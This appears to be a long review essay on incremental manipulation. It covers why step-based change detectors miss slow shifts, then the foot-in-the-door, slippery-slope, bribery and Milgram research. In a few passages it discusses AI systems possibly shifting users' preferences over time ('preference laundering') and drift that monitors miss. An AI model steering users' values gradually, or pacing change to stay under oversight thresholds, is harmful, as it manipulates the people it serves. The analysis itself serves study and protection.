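# Incremental manipulation and the limits of detecting sudden changes in preference

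## What a change threshold watches for, and why small steps matter

Incremental manipulation means changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour a great deal through steps that each look harmless. It occurs in the grooming of children, in recruitment into some high-control religious groups, and in relationships where one partner gradually takes over the other's life. More recently, researchers have raised the same worry about chatbots and other AI systems that interact with one person over months. Relatives, teachers, engineers of monitoring systems and others who might step in tend to look for sudden change, so they can miss manipulation that happens slowly.

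Suppose a woman rates each month, from 0 to 100, how much she trusts her family to want the best for her. She starts at 80, and an alarm rings whenever her rating changes by more than 10 points from one month to the next. The alarm rings if her rating drops to 20 in a single month, but not if it falls by 2 points a month and reaches 20 after thirty months.

Her path over those months is a *preference trajectory*, a term that also covers beliefs and behaviour. Her *displacement* is the distance between where she started and where she is now, which is 60 points on either route. The alarm is a *step detector*, which rings when the change between two successive readings exceeds a set threshold, regardless of her displacement.

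A different alarm would have caught the slow decline. It would compare her current rating with her first one, a *fixed baseline* that nobody updates, and ring when the two differed by more than 20 points. After ten months her rating is 60, exactly 20 points down, so the alarm is still silent. It rings in month 11, when her rating reaches 58, with 38 points of the decline still to come. If the alarm kept the 20-point threshold but compared her rating with the average of her previous twelve, it would be using a *moving baseline*, a reference point that changes as she does. That average would fall with her ratings and never be more than 13 points above the latest one, so the alarm would miss the whole decline.

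Lowering the step detector's threshold would cause many false alarms, because ratings vary at random. If the random error in each rating follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, a 2-point alarm will go off in about seven months out of ten when nothing is happening. The 10-point alarm will go off by chance about once in thirteen months, and the slow decline hardly changes that rate. Over thirty months, we would expect 2.3 alarms for a woman whose trust is steady and 2.9 for the woman who is losing trust. Cumulative-sum detectors, which add up small deviations over time, do better but have limits of their own.

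### Who is doing the moving

Nothing in the example so far shows that anyone caused the woman to cool towards her family. She might have done so by herself, which would make the decline *natural drift*. An *induced shift* is the part of a change that an influencer caused, measured against what would have happened without the influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this comparison into a mathematical model of people who use AI systems. They measure the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's actual conduct and those expected under some reference conduct. The woman lives through the thirty months only once, so we can only estimate what her preferences would have been without the influence.

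An induced shift in preference is not necessarily manipulation, since a good argument induces one too. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main competing views. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to fit into this definition, because most people would call them manipulative even though they are obvious to their targets. Radim Belohrad argues instead that manipulators conceal their intentions. This fits incremental cases well, since someone may see every request clearly without knowing where the series leads, but it does not fit a teenager who nags for a new phone and conceals nothing. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition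 covers both kinds of case, because it requires either deception or "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. A workable definition close to his is influence, fast or slow, that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, where open reasons would not have sufficed.

A *value-learning AI* infers what its *principal* (the person or group whose wishes it ought to serve) wants from what the principal does and says, then acts on the inference. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target. If somebody shifts the principal by 2 points a month, this baseline shifts too, and the assistant serves the altered preferences just as it served the old ones. The same paper says that tying the assistant to historical preferences has the opposite fault, because the assistant falls further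 out of step as the world changes. The assistant may also cause the shift. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a process in which a system's own objectives become the user's preferences after long interaction. The paper raises this as a possibility, without a measured case.

### Why a jump looks suspicious

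Watching for sudden shifts is reasonable because, if people's values ordinarily change slowly, a sudden shift suggests an unusual cause, possibly an outside influence.

The premise has good support. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and asked them seven times how much they cared about things like security, achievement and helping others. They then measured how well people kept their rank relative to one another. A correlation of 1 means that nobody changed rank, and 0 means that the early ranking is no guide to the later one. The correlation averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and was 0.44 over the whole twelve years. If the changes between neighbouring surveys had lasted and accumulated, the correlation would have fallen to about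 0.02 after six intervals. Most of the movement must therefore have been temporary or due to error in the answers. Earlier studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, fit this reading. They found that people's ratings of their values correlate at only 0.75 even six weeks apart, which is too short a time for much real change.

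American survey data lead to the same conclusion. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) took 183 questions from a national survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart, and fitted two kinds of model to the 536 sets of answers. In one, people have settled dispositions and depart from them only temporarily, while in the other, changes tend to last into the next interview. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the lasting-change model in 16 per cent, with the rest undecided. The lasting-change model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a change in a respondent's answer will not be permanent.

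That advice supports the premise but weakens the case for treating a jump as an alarm. Most jumps in a rating are noise, so it makes sense to measure again. A jump that persists in the second measurement does suggest an unusual cause, but many unusual causes are innocent. Smallenbroek and Stanciu list events after which researchers have found shifts in values, including migration, bringing up children, terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. A jump is evidence of manipulation only to the extent that manipulators produce jumps more often than other life events do, and a patient manipulator produces hardly any. The surveys also describe whole populations, and Vaisey and Kiley note that their method cannot show how many respondents are changing permanently. These samples could therefore include a few people under sustained pressure without any noticeable effect on the averages.

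### Sudden changes that are sound

New evidence can justify a change in preference, however sudden. If the woman opens a bank statement and finds that her brother has been emptying her account, her trust in him may fall by 60 points in an afternoon, and she would be right to trust him that much less.

Some people also report a reordering of their values that no single piece of evidence explains. In *Quantum Change*, Miller and C'de Baca (2001) distinguish abrupt personal transformations from the usual gradual, cumulative kind of change. *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind* (2022), an article from CASAA, the University of New Mexico's addiction research centre, reports that people in Miller's research told him that what had mattered most to them now mattered less, and that things they had thought unimportant had become important. They felt that the change had happened to them, and did not describe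 it as a conclusion they had reasoned their way to. This makes it harder to sort good jumps from bad ones by asking whether the person can give an argument. The evidence consists of people's accounts of their own lives, which may well make a change seem tidier and quicker than it was.

Psychotherapy research has firmer figures, though for symptoms rather than values. A "sudden gain" is a marked improvement from one session to the next that lasts. *Sudden gains in face-to-face and internet-based cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which 14 to 62 per cent of patients had a sudden gain, about 35 per cent on average. Those patients tended to be doing better at the end of treatment and at follow-up.

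Researchers need something very like a step detector to find sudden gains in psychotherapy. *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy* (Claus, Raulfs and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to monitor 300 patients at a training clinic in Bielefeld, Germany, with a short questionnaire before each session. To count as a sudden gain, an improvement must be larger than measurement error would explain and at least 25 per cent of the previous session's score. The average over the three sessions before it must also be clearly worse than the average over the three sessions after it, which screens out brief fluctuations. When the monitoring system flags a patient, a researcher telephones within ten working days and asks what the patient thinks caused the change. Waiting for the three later sessions would delay that call by about a month, so the team flags patients provisionally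 and applies the full test afterwards. A protection scheme could borrow the telephone call, which treats a jump as a reason to ask what happened without assuming that the answer will be worrying.

### Slow changes, manipulated and legitimate

The woman's ratings could decline steadily to 20 over thirty months in either of two ways. In one, she has a new partner who remarks that her sister sounded cold on the phone, and later that her mother never asks about her work. By the third year, she has stopped visiting either of them. In the other, she grew up in a violent home and has begun to see a therapist, who tells her at the outset that they will look at how her family treated her. Her final rating of 20 is justified in this case. The monthly ratings are identical in both cases, so no alarm based on the ratings alone can tell them apart, whatever its threshold or baseline.

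This difficulty runs through every case of incremental manipulation, because much of the best change in people's lives, such as education and growing up, is also slow, cumulative and partly steered by somebody else. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long-running German studies and found that people's values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly. The young change most. When Leijen and colleagues compared the order in which each person ranked their values in 2008 with the order in 2020, the correlation averaged 0.64 for Baby-boomers and 0.48 for Millennials. A fixed baseline therefore goes out of date fastest for the young, and an alarm based on what someone believed at sixteen would flag many people who had merely grown up.

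Measuring the induced shift does not remove the problem, because successful teachers also induce shifts, and a child has no unsteered upbringing to use as a comparison. Kanwal and Tran accept this and suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. They also point out that moral education and public health campaigns set out to change what people want, and that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their existing path includes addiction or violence.

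The two histories differ in how the change came about. The therapist told her patient what they were doing and why, and the patient could have argued, slowed down or left. The partner's remarks worked because she did not know what they were for. Telling the two apart means looking beyond the ratings to how the other person behaved. Mistaking either one for the other does harm. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays on AI, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A protective relative who treats the therapist as a threat makes the second mistake.

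### Three claims about small steps

Warnings about gradual manipulation often fail to distinguish three claims: that small steps win more compliance, that people notice them less, and that formal detectors miss them. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim about compliance concerns what people agree to. An experimenter can test it by asking some people for a small favour and then a large one, asking others for only the large one, and comparing how many in each group agree to the large favour. The claim doesn't depend on whether people notice they are being pushed. Nagging, for example, is a long series of small pushes that the person being nagged does notice.

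To show that people notice small steps less, researchers would have to shift two groups' preferences by the same amount, one gradually and one at once, and ask both what they had noticed. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, define drift as a gradual and "often unnoticed" shift away from a baseline, and hold that people who talk to chatbots are probably unaware of it. They suggest that users watch for outward signs, such as repeatedly rephrasing the same question. Their paper is a framework for future research and reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but doesn't measure its size. Whether a change is noticed also depends on how often the observer sees the person. The woman's partner, who sees her every day, may notice no change, while a cousin who visits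 once a year meets someone 24 points less trusting than at the last visit.

A detector that checks only the size of each step will miss a large change made in small steps, whatever the psychology involved. Thirty moves of 2 points pass under a 10-point threshold even if the woman notices all of them, and even if she would have agreed to the whole 60 points had someone asked. The result does depend on how often someone takes the reading. With yearly readings, the same moves would trigger the 10-point alarm at the end of the first year, though natural drift would also have more time to trigger it. Kanwal and Tran's solution is to limit the total change as well as each step. Whether real manipulators stay below such thresholds, and why, is still an empirical question. Some may pace themselves because they know somebody is watching, while others have never thought about detection and go slowly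 because the person would otherwise balk.

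## Foot-in-the-door requests: the original experiments and their replications

People who have agreed to a small favour are somewhat more likely to agree to a large one afterwards. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it is the usual evidence for the claim that people comply more when requests grow in small steps. Freedman and Fraser reported the first two experiments on it, both conducted in Palo Alto, California, in *Compliance without pressure* (1966).

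### The two original experiments

For the household-products experiment, the researchers picked 156 women at random from the telephone directory. A caller from the "California Consumers' Group" asked some of them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, these women received a second call asking whether five or six men could come into their homes for two hours to count and classify everything they had. Of these women, 52.8 per cent agreed, compared with about 22 per cent of women who had received no earlier call.

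The earlier call might have worked simply by making the caller less of a stranger, so Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. In one, the caller asked whether the women would answer the soap questions but then said he was only lining up respondents, and 33.3 per cent later agreed to the visit. In the other, he described his organisation and asked for nothing, and 27.8 per cent agreed. Neither figure was reliably higher than the 22 per cent (Dolinski, 2016, *Techniques of Social Influence*), so familiarity explains little of the effect.

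About a third of the women asked to answer the caller's soap questions refused. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points out that Freedman and Fraser kept these women in their percentages, although none of them later agreed to the visit. Among women who did answer the questions, the rate must have been nearly 80 per cent. Counting everyone is fairer than comparing that figure with the control group's 22 per cent, because the control group still contained the sort of people who refuse everything.

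In the yard-sign experiment, researchers first made one of four small requests to some residents, asking them to put a three-inch sign in a window or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request each resident had received, asked to put up a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house for seven to ten days. Only 4 of the 24 residents with no earlier visit agreed (17 per cent), compared with 19 of the 25 whom researchers had asked to display the small safe-driving sign (76 per cent). After each of the other small requests, about 47 per cent agreed, including after the petition about California's beauty, which shared neither its subject nor its task with the large sign.

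The second visitor was a stranger who gave no hint of a connection with the first, so residents were not doing a favor for someone they already knew. Random assignment also provides a comparison that we lack when we look at one person's life. About 4 of those 25 residents would have agreed to the big sign anyway, so the small sign caused roughly 15 of the 19 agreements, though we cannot tell which 15.

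Freedman and Fraser's experiment has two weaknesses. They reported that residents agreed to the small requests at similar rates, but not how many agreed. Textbooks often say that nearly everyone did, but Macmillan Learning could find no basis for this in the paper. So the experiment strictly shows the effect of asking for a small favour, whether or not people grant it. The researchers also made the same small request of every house on a block. Neighbours may be alike or talk to each other, in which case the 112 answers provide less information than 112 independent ones would.

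### Why one agreement might lead to another

Freedman and Fraser suggested that the small favour changes how people see themselves. A woman who puts up a little sign without pressure or pay may conclude that she is the kind of person who supports good causes, and agreeing to the big sign then fits how she sees herself. Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that we learn some of our own attitudes the way we learn other people's, by looking at behaviour and asking whether anything outside the person explains it.

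If the theory is right, payment should undermine the effect, because paid people can attribute their behaviour to the money. Dolinski describes a test in which Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir telephoned people and asked for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had given the short interview unpaid, 64.3 per cent agreed, compared with 45 per cent of people who had received no earlier call and 33.3 per cent of those paid $1.50 for the short interview. The theory also implies that people learn about themselves from refusing, and *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports results that fit. Compliance with a medium-sized request was 52 per cent after a small request, 33 per cent after none, and 22 per cent after a large one.

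Robert Cialdini's simpler explanation is that people like their actions to match, so they remember what they did last time and do it again, without necessarily seeing themselves differently. He, Trost and Newsom measured how much people cared about being consistent, asked some of them three quick questions about television, and then asked everyone to fill in a 50-item questionnaire. The quick questions made no real difference among people who cared little about consistency (68 per cent agreed after them and 71 per cent without them), but raised agreement from 50 to 66 per cent among people who cared a lot. This support is weaker than it looks, because each of the last two percentages comes from only about 50 people. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and the increase only brought the people who cared a lot about consistency up to the level of everyone else.

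According to commitment theory, a related view, an act binds people to similar acts if they felt free to refuse and had no reason beyond goodwill. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts this with "slacktivism", in which a small show of support replaces doing more, and notes that not all studies have found the commitment effect. There is also reason to doubt that free choice matters so much. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some of them against their own opinions. People who did so ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay, but among them, those given a free choice did not differ significantly from those given little choice. Writing the essay may simply have made people think of arguments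 for the other side.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes operate at once and that their combined effect can be positive, zero or negative. Besides self-perception, consistency and commitment, he includes conformity, the causes to which people attribute behaviour, and reactance, the urge to resist when we feel pushed. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found that a small request raised compliance with a larger one if a different person made the larger request or the same person made it two days later. When the same person made the larger request immediately, people agreed less often than if they had heard only that request. Reactance would explain this, perhaps because the quick return made the purpose of the small request obvious.

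Burger's account fits the technique's mixed record well, but partly because it includes so many processes. It can attribute higher compliance after a small request to self-perception and lower compliance to reactance. The account is testable only where it predicts in advance which process will be stronger.

### Looking for the change in self-image

If the small favour works by changing how people see themselves, researchers should be able to measure that change. In *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, Dillard (1990) asked people to address envelopes for an environmental organisation. He varied the size of the favour and whether people carried it out or only agreed to do it. One to three weeks later, another experimenter asked some of them about their attitudes to environmental protection and asked others to spend several hours building a hiking trail.

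People who had agreed to help with the envelopes had more pro-environmental attitudes than a control group and were more willing to work on the trail. On a strict reading of self-perception theory, a bigger favour, or one that people actually carried out, should have strengthened both effects, since it gives people more behaviour to draw conclusions from. Neither the size of the favour nor carrying it out affected attitudes or compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the household-products experiment, where women who answered the soap questions later complied more than women who had only agreed to answer them. Dillard concluded that the strict theory fails, but that people might still draw a looser inference about themselves from having said yes.

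Even the looser version needs evidence that the people whose attitudes changed were the ones who then complied. Dillard could not show this because he measured attitudes in one set of people and compliance in another. Dolinski reports that Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured both in the same people. They asked participants for five to ten minutes' help in preparing an experiment, had them rate their own altruism, and then asked them to take part in a much longer study. The small favour raised both self-rated altruism and compliance. However, participants who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely than the control group to agree to the long study, and the extra agreements came from those whose view of themselves had not changed.

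Dolinski also objects that people receive dozens of other requests in the two weeks between a small sign and a big one, and refuse some of them. If every answer changed their view of themselves, that view would fluctuate far more than it does. He suggests that people grant small favours almost automatically and think about them only when a large request makes them stop. They may then remember the earlier favour and conclude that they are the kind of person who does such things. On this account, a resident need not have changed at all during the two weeks, and a monthly questionnaire about her values would have shown no difference. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still argues that changes in self-image can raise compliance, and thinks there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms.

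### How large the effect is

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled the existing experiments and found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one was .17. If 22 per cent of people would agree to a large request made on its own, a correlation of .17 means that about 38 per cent would agree after a small one. The equivalent correlation is about .32 for the main comparison in the household-products experiment, and about .59 for the comparison between the matching signs and the control group.

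Small samples are one likely reason for the difference. A researcher needs about 270 people across the two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of .17, and the matching-sign comparison had 49. With 49 people, the correlation in the sample must be about .28 or higher to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so an experiment of that size can detect a true correlation of .17 only by overestimating it.

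The 1984 analysis also found that the effect depended on whether the small request came with an incentive, and that it was no weaker after a long delay than after a short one. The delay result does not contradict Chartrand and colleagues, because waiting may matter only when the same person asks twice, and an average over many experiments can hide that. A more demanding first favour did not produce a larger effect, which is more worrying for self-perception theory. The technique worked only when the requests were for a good cause.

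Guéguen and colleagues (2013) list further meta-analyses from 1986, 1999 and 2005 that also show an effect on compliance. But Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, observe that the pooled effects tend to be low and that nobody has again obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

Some of the larger effects reported since then are based only on what people said they would do. Guéguen and colleagues had a young woman stop men in the street and ask them to take home a 45-question survey about food. With no earlier request, 30 per cent agreed. When she first asked eight short questions about odd jobs, 60 per cent agreed if the questions invited the answer "no" and 83 per cent if they invited "yes". Dolinski criticises the researchers for reporting only the percentages who agreed, although they had handed out stamped envelopes and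 could have counted how many surveys came back.

The same gap between agreeing and doing appears in research on the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, in which the requester first asks for something extreme, expecting a refusal, and then asks for what he wanted all along. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of .14 for agreeing to the request and .08 for carrying it out. In the 1984 analysis, the door-in-the-face effect appeared only when the smaller request followed quickly, but at .15 it was about the same size as the foot-in-the-door effect. A requester who starts far too high can therefore gain about as much as one who starts low, which counts against the idea that small steps are especially effective.

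### Repeating the household-products study

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and compliance had fallen over the decade. They attribute the results to the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning its closeness to ordinary life. Compliance with such a request depends on how people in a given place and decade feel about strangers who telephone. Macmillan Learning asks what woman today would let five or six unknown men into her home for two hours because of a phone call.

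The failed replication in 2013 is therefore only modest evidence against the foot-in-the-door effect in general. If nearly everyone is determined to refuse the large request, making a small one first can do little to increase compliance, and an effect of .17 is easy to miss in any case. But the failure does show that a requester can't rely on the effect in every setting.

### From a second agreement to a change in values

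The experiments support a small average increase in compliance with a second request, at least when the cause is good and nobody pays for the first favour, but they do not show a lasting change in values. Freedman and Fraser recorded one answer to one large request and did not return months later to ask whether the residents cared more about road safety or would have accepted another sign. Dillard's attitude scores come closest to evidence of a change in preference, but he collected them within three weeks. If, as Dolinski's account suggests, the comparison covered only people who had agreed to address envelopes, some of the difference may have existed beforehand, because those people probably already liked the cause.

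The procedure is also a poor model of a slow change in preferences because it has only two steps, and the second is very large. A detector that measured the size of each request would have flagged the request to put up a sign that hid the front of the house. Milgram's graded electric shocks and later experiments on ethical slippery slopes are closer models because they raise the stakes over many steps.

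It is also uncertain how far the result carries over to abuse, because the effect seems to depend on the request serving a good cause. An abuser's aim is not a good cause, though he may present each request as a kindness to somebody. Requests for sensitive disclosures are a partial exception. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig found that people were more willing to answer intrusive telephone questions, such as ones about income or pornography, if the caller first asked milder personal questions. The increase was in double digits, but the study measured willingness to answer survey questions, not a change in what people wanted to keep private.

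## Experiments that compare gradual with abrupt change

The two-request experiments show that agreeing to a small favour can make people more likely to agree to a larger one, but they do not compare gradual with abrupt change. That comparison requires bringing two groups to the same end point, one through small steps and the other in a single jump, and seeing which group goes along more readily. Researchers have tried this with people who watch someone else's conduct get worse and with people whose own conduct is being studied. The results conflict, and an attempt to replicate the best-known one failed.

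### Watching someone else's honesty slip

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments in which people checked estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. In the first, 76 people, most of them students, saw sixteen photographs of a jar that always held about $10, each with an estimate underneath. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other half saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

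To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. Approval earned them 4 per cent of the estimate, but one time in ten the computer checked, and they lost $5 if the estimate was too far out. Over the last six rounds, people who had seen the slow rise approved 52 per cent of the estimates, while those who had seen the jump approved 24 per cent. The gap was widest in round 12, when 61 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second approved the estimate.

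On these terms, someone certain that a $14 estimate was false would gain only about 6 cents on average by signing, while someone who gave it an even chance of being accurate would gain about 31 cents. The slow rise could therefore have worked by creating doubt. In the second experiment, Gino and Bazerman looked for such doubt by asking 74 people for their own estimates after round 12. The average was $11.14 after the slow rise and $10.23 after the jump. If we take these figures at face value, the slow rise had shifted people's baseline for what $10 in pennies looks like, but only about a quarter of the way from $10 to $14. Someone who believed that the jar held $11.14 should still have rejected an estimate of $14.

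The other two experiments tested whether greed explained the approvals. When participants received a fixed fee, they approved 31 per cent of the estimates after a slow rise and 16 per cent after a jump. When they earned $1 for each correct verdict, the figures were 19 and 3 per cent. People who had seen the slow rise also decided faster and completed word fragments with fewer words like "cheat" and "fraud". Gino and Bazerman concluded that part of the effect was unconscious.

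In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" after taking part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino record who collected the data for their joint work. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. His statement gives no sample size for the replication, so it is hard to judge whether the new result rules out a small effect or only one as large as the original. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on the 2009 figures. Bazerman also helped to repeat a study from another paper he wrote with Gino, on how chance outcomes affect moral judgments. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, by Li, Moore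 and colleagues (2025), reports that this study failed to replicate as well.

Even a successful replication would have been hard to interpret. By round 11, the slow-rise group had seen seven estimates outside the permitted range, and the other group had seen none. The slow-rise group may have got used to inflated figures, in which case the same figures in shuffled order would have worked just as well. The other group had also seen ten accurate examples in a row, which would help them spot a false one.

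Gino and Bazerman's example was an accountant who approves a client's statements every year while the client bends the rules a little further each time. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, asked auditors to evaluate decisions of this sort by financial executives. The auditors did not react to whether the executives had progressed gradually from smaller indiscretions. This counts against the idea that gradual decline makes professional observers less alert, but it is not reassuring, because a history of small indiscretions ought to make an auditor more suspicious.

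The auditors ignored the history but reacted to the chief financial officer's manner, and saw a higher risk of fraud when he or she set a negative tone. This was the wrong warning sign. In a companion study, executives were willing to misreport earnings when the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, while a negative tone did not ease the move from minor indiscretions to misreporting.

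### Whether judging is like seeing

Gino and Bazerman based their explanation partly on vision research by Daniel Simons, which shows that people often fail to notice gradual changes right in front of them. They suggest that people similarly fail to notice when someone's ethics gradually erode. The failed replication does not affect the findings about vision, so the comparison is worth considering separately.

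Gradual changes in a picture and in a friend's behaviour are alike in one respect: anyone who compares the present only with the recent past will find little difference at any given moment. But people who judge conduct often have an earlier record and a rule to judge by, which someone looking at a changing picture usually lacks. The participants with the pennies knew the 10 per cent rule, and an auditor can check the accounts from three years ago. A friend's values also change over months, with long gaps between meetings, so noticing the change depends more on memory than on attention.

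Motive also affects whether people report a change. A viewer gains nothing by missing a change in a photograph, but an auditor who objects may lose a client, and a sister who objects may lose touch with her sibling. When someone doesn't object to a slow decline, we can't tell from the silence alone whether she missed it or saw it and preferred not to say so. The remedy depends on which it was, because a record of how things used to be would help someone who hadn't noticed but would do little for someone who was afraid to speak.

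### Temptations that grow

Small steps may also affect the person who takes them. David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), which reports four studies of people with repeated chances to cheat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, a summary for general readers, describes one of the studies. Seventy-three students solved maths problems in three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. A hidden code on the worksheets let the researchers check later who had taken too much.

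In the last round, every student could claim $2.50 for each correct answer. One group had received 25 cents per answer in the first round and $1 in the second, another had received nothing in either round, and a third had received $2.50 throughout. Students whose pay had risen gradually cheated at about double the rate of the others.

This design is better than the one with the pennies because it includes a group offered $2.50 throughout. These students had just as much practice at cheating, and for higher stakes, so practice alone cannot explain why the gradual group cheated more. A feeling of being owed money after two poorly paid rounds cannot explain it either, because the students who had earned nothing had more reason to feel that way and cheated less. The weakness is the small sample, about 24 students per group.

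In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) reanalysed data from another of Welsh's studies. Over fifty rounds, 92 people judged which side of a box held more dots, and could earn more by giving false answers. For some, opportunities to cheat increased as the task went on, while for others they came only in the final five rounds. In those last rounds, 26.1 per cent of the gradual group gave the better-paid answer every time, compared with 6.5 per cent of the abrupt group, or 12 people against 3 if the groups were equal in size.

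Welsh and his colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse themselves from their own standards. Just before the final rounds, they asked participants how much they agreed with various statements, for example that picking the wrong side occasionally was no big deal. The gradual group made more excuses, and people who made more excuses cheated more. However, Reeck and Ariely report that everyone they classed as a continuous cheater had begun the unbroken run of better-paid answers before the questionnaire, so the excuses could have followed the cheating instead of causing it.

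Reeck and Ariely's experiments suggest that cheating can become a habit even when the temptation stays the same. In a pilot study with 36 students, the reward for a false answer didn't change over a hundred trials, yet 19 of the students eventually gave the better-paid answer every time. On average they started doing so around trial 41, and from then on they answered faster, as if they had stopped considering each case. The study had no comparison group, but it shows that people can move gradually into cheating without anyone planning the steps for them.

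In a later experiment with 79 people, half saw a running total of their earnings after each trial, and the other half saw a running count of how often they had chosen each side. Of those who saw their earnings, 45 per cent became continuous cheaters, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw the count. Each trial looked trivial on its own, but the count showed people how they had behaved so far. Continuous cheaters later rated their own behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs. They seem to have known what they were doing, at least when asked, and the count may have reduced cheating by making that knowledge harder to ignore.

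Welsh's team also found a way to reduce the effect. Participants cheated less if the team asked them, before their last chance to cheat, to write down an outcome they badly wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. Like the running count, this acted on the person being tempted rather than relying on an outside observer to spot the change.

### A bribe offered all at once

Experiments on bribery gave the opposite result. In the four studies in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017), people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so directly than when they had first engaged in a minor form of it. *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article co-written by two of the researchers, explains the game they used. Each player runs a construction company and bids against a competitor for a public contract worth $120,000.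 If the bids are equal, the two companies split the contract, unless the player has bribed the official in charge.

In the gradual version, players could first invite the official to a banquet, which would win them half of all later ties. They could then offer a paid trip to Paris, which would win them every tie. In the abrupt version, the trip was the only bribe they could offer. More players offered the trip in the abrupt version, whether they played online or in person and for real or imaginary money. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, and players' judgments of the bribes did not explain the difference either. They suggest that people find it easier to keep thinking well of themselves after one serious lapse, which they can call an exception, than after several smaller ones.

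Rose and colleagues found that executives under a kind chief financial officer were willing to misreport regardless of whether they had already started down a slippery slope. So for people's own conduct, small steps increase wrongdoing in one set of studies, reduce it in another and appear to make no difference in a third.

The designs differ in ways that might explain this. Welsh's students claimed money for problems they had not solved in every round, and only the sum grew. No one asked them to decide whether to become cheats. In the bribery game, the banquet and the trip are separate acts that the player must openly choose, so the gradual route requires two corrupt choices. A player who wants an advantage but dislikes blatant bribery can also stop at the banquet, a compromise the abrupt version doesn't offer.

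Small steps may therefore lead people to go further when one step is hard to tell from the next, and less far when each step requires a new decision. This explanation fits both sets of results, but I would not put much weight on it because neither team varied how distinct the steps were.

A manipulator may make a remark that is easy to let pass, such as that somebody's sister sounded cold, or a request that forces a decision each time, such as asking for a loan.

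### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments used a much longer series of distinct steps. Participants believed they were helping to study whether punishment improves learning. Each time a man in the next room made a mistake, the experimenter told them to shock him using the next of thirty switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Participants did not know the shocks were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants continued to 450 volts.

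In 1981 Stephen Gilbert proposed that the graded series of shocks helped to produce this obedience because it had no natural stopping point. Someone who has just given a shock of 150 volts will struggle to explain why 165 is unacceptable, since almost any reason would also apply to the shock he has just given. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, describe this as the foot-in-the-door technique applied repeatedly, and note that nobody had yet demonstrated it in Milgram's setting. The obvious test is to ask people to begin at a dangerous voltage and see whether more of them refuse.

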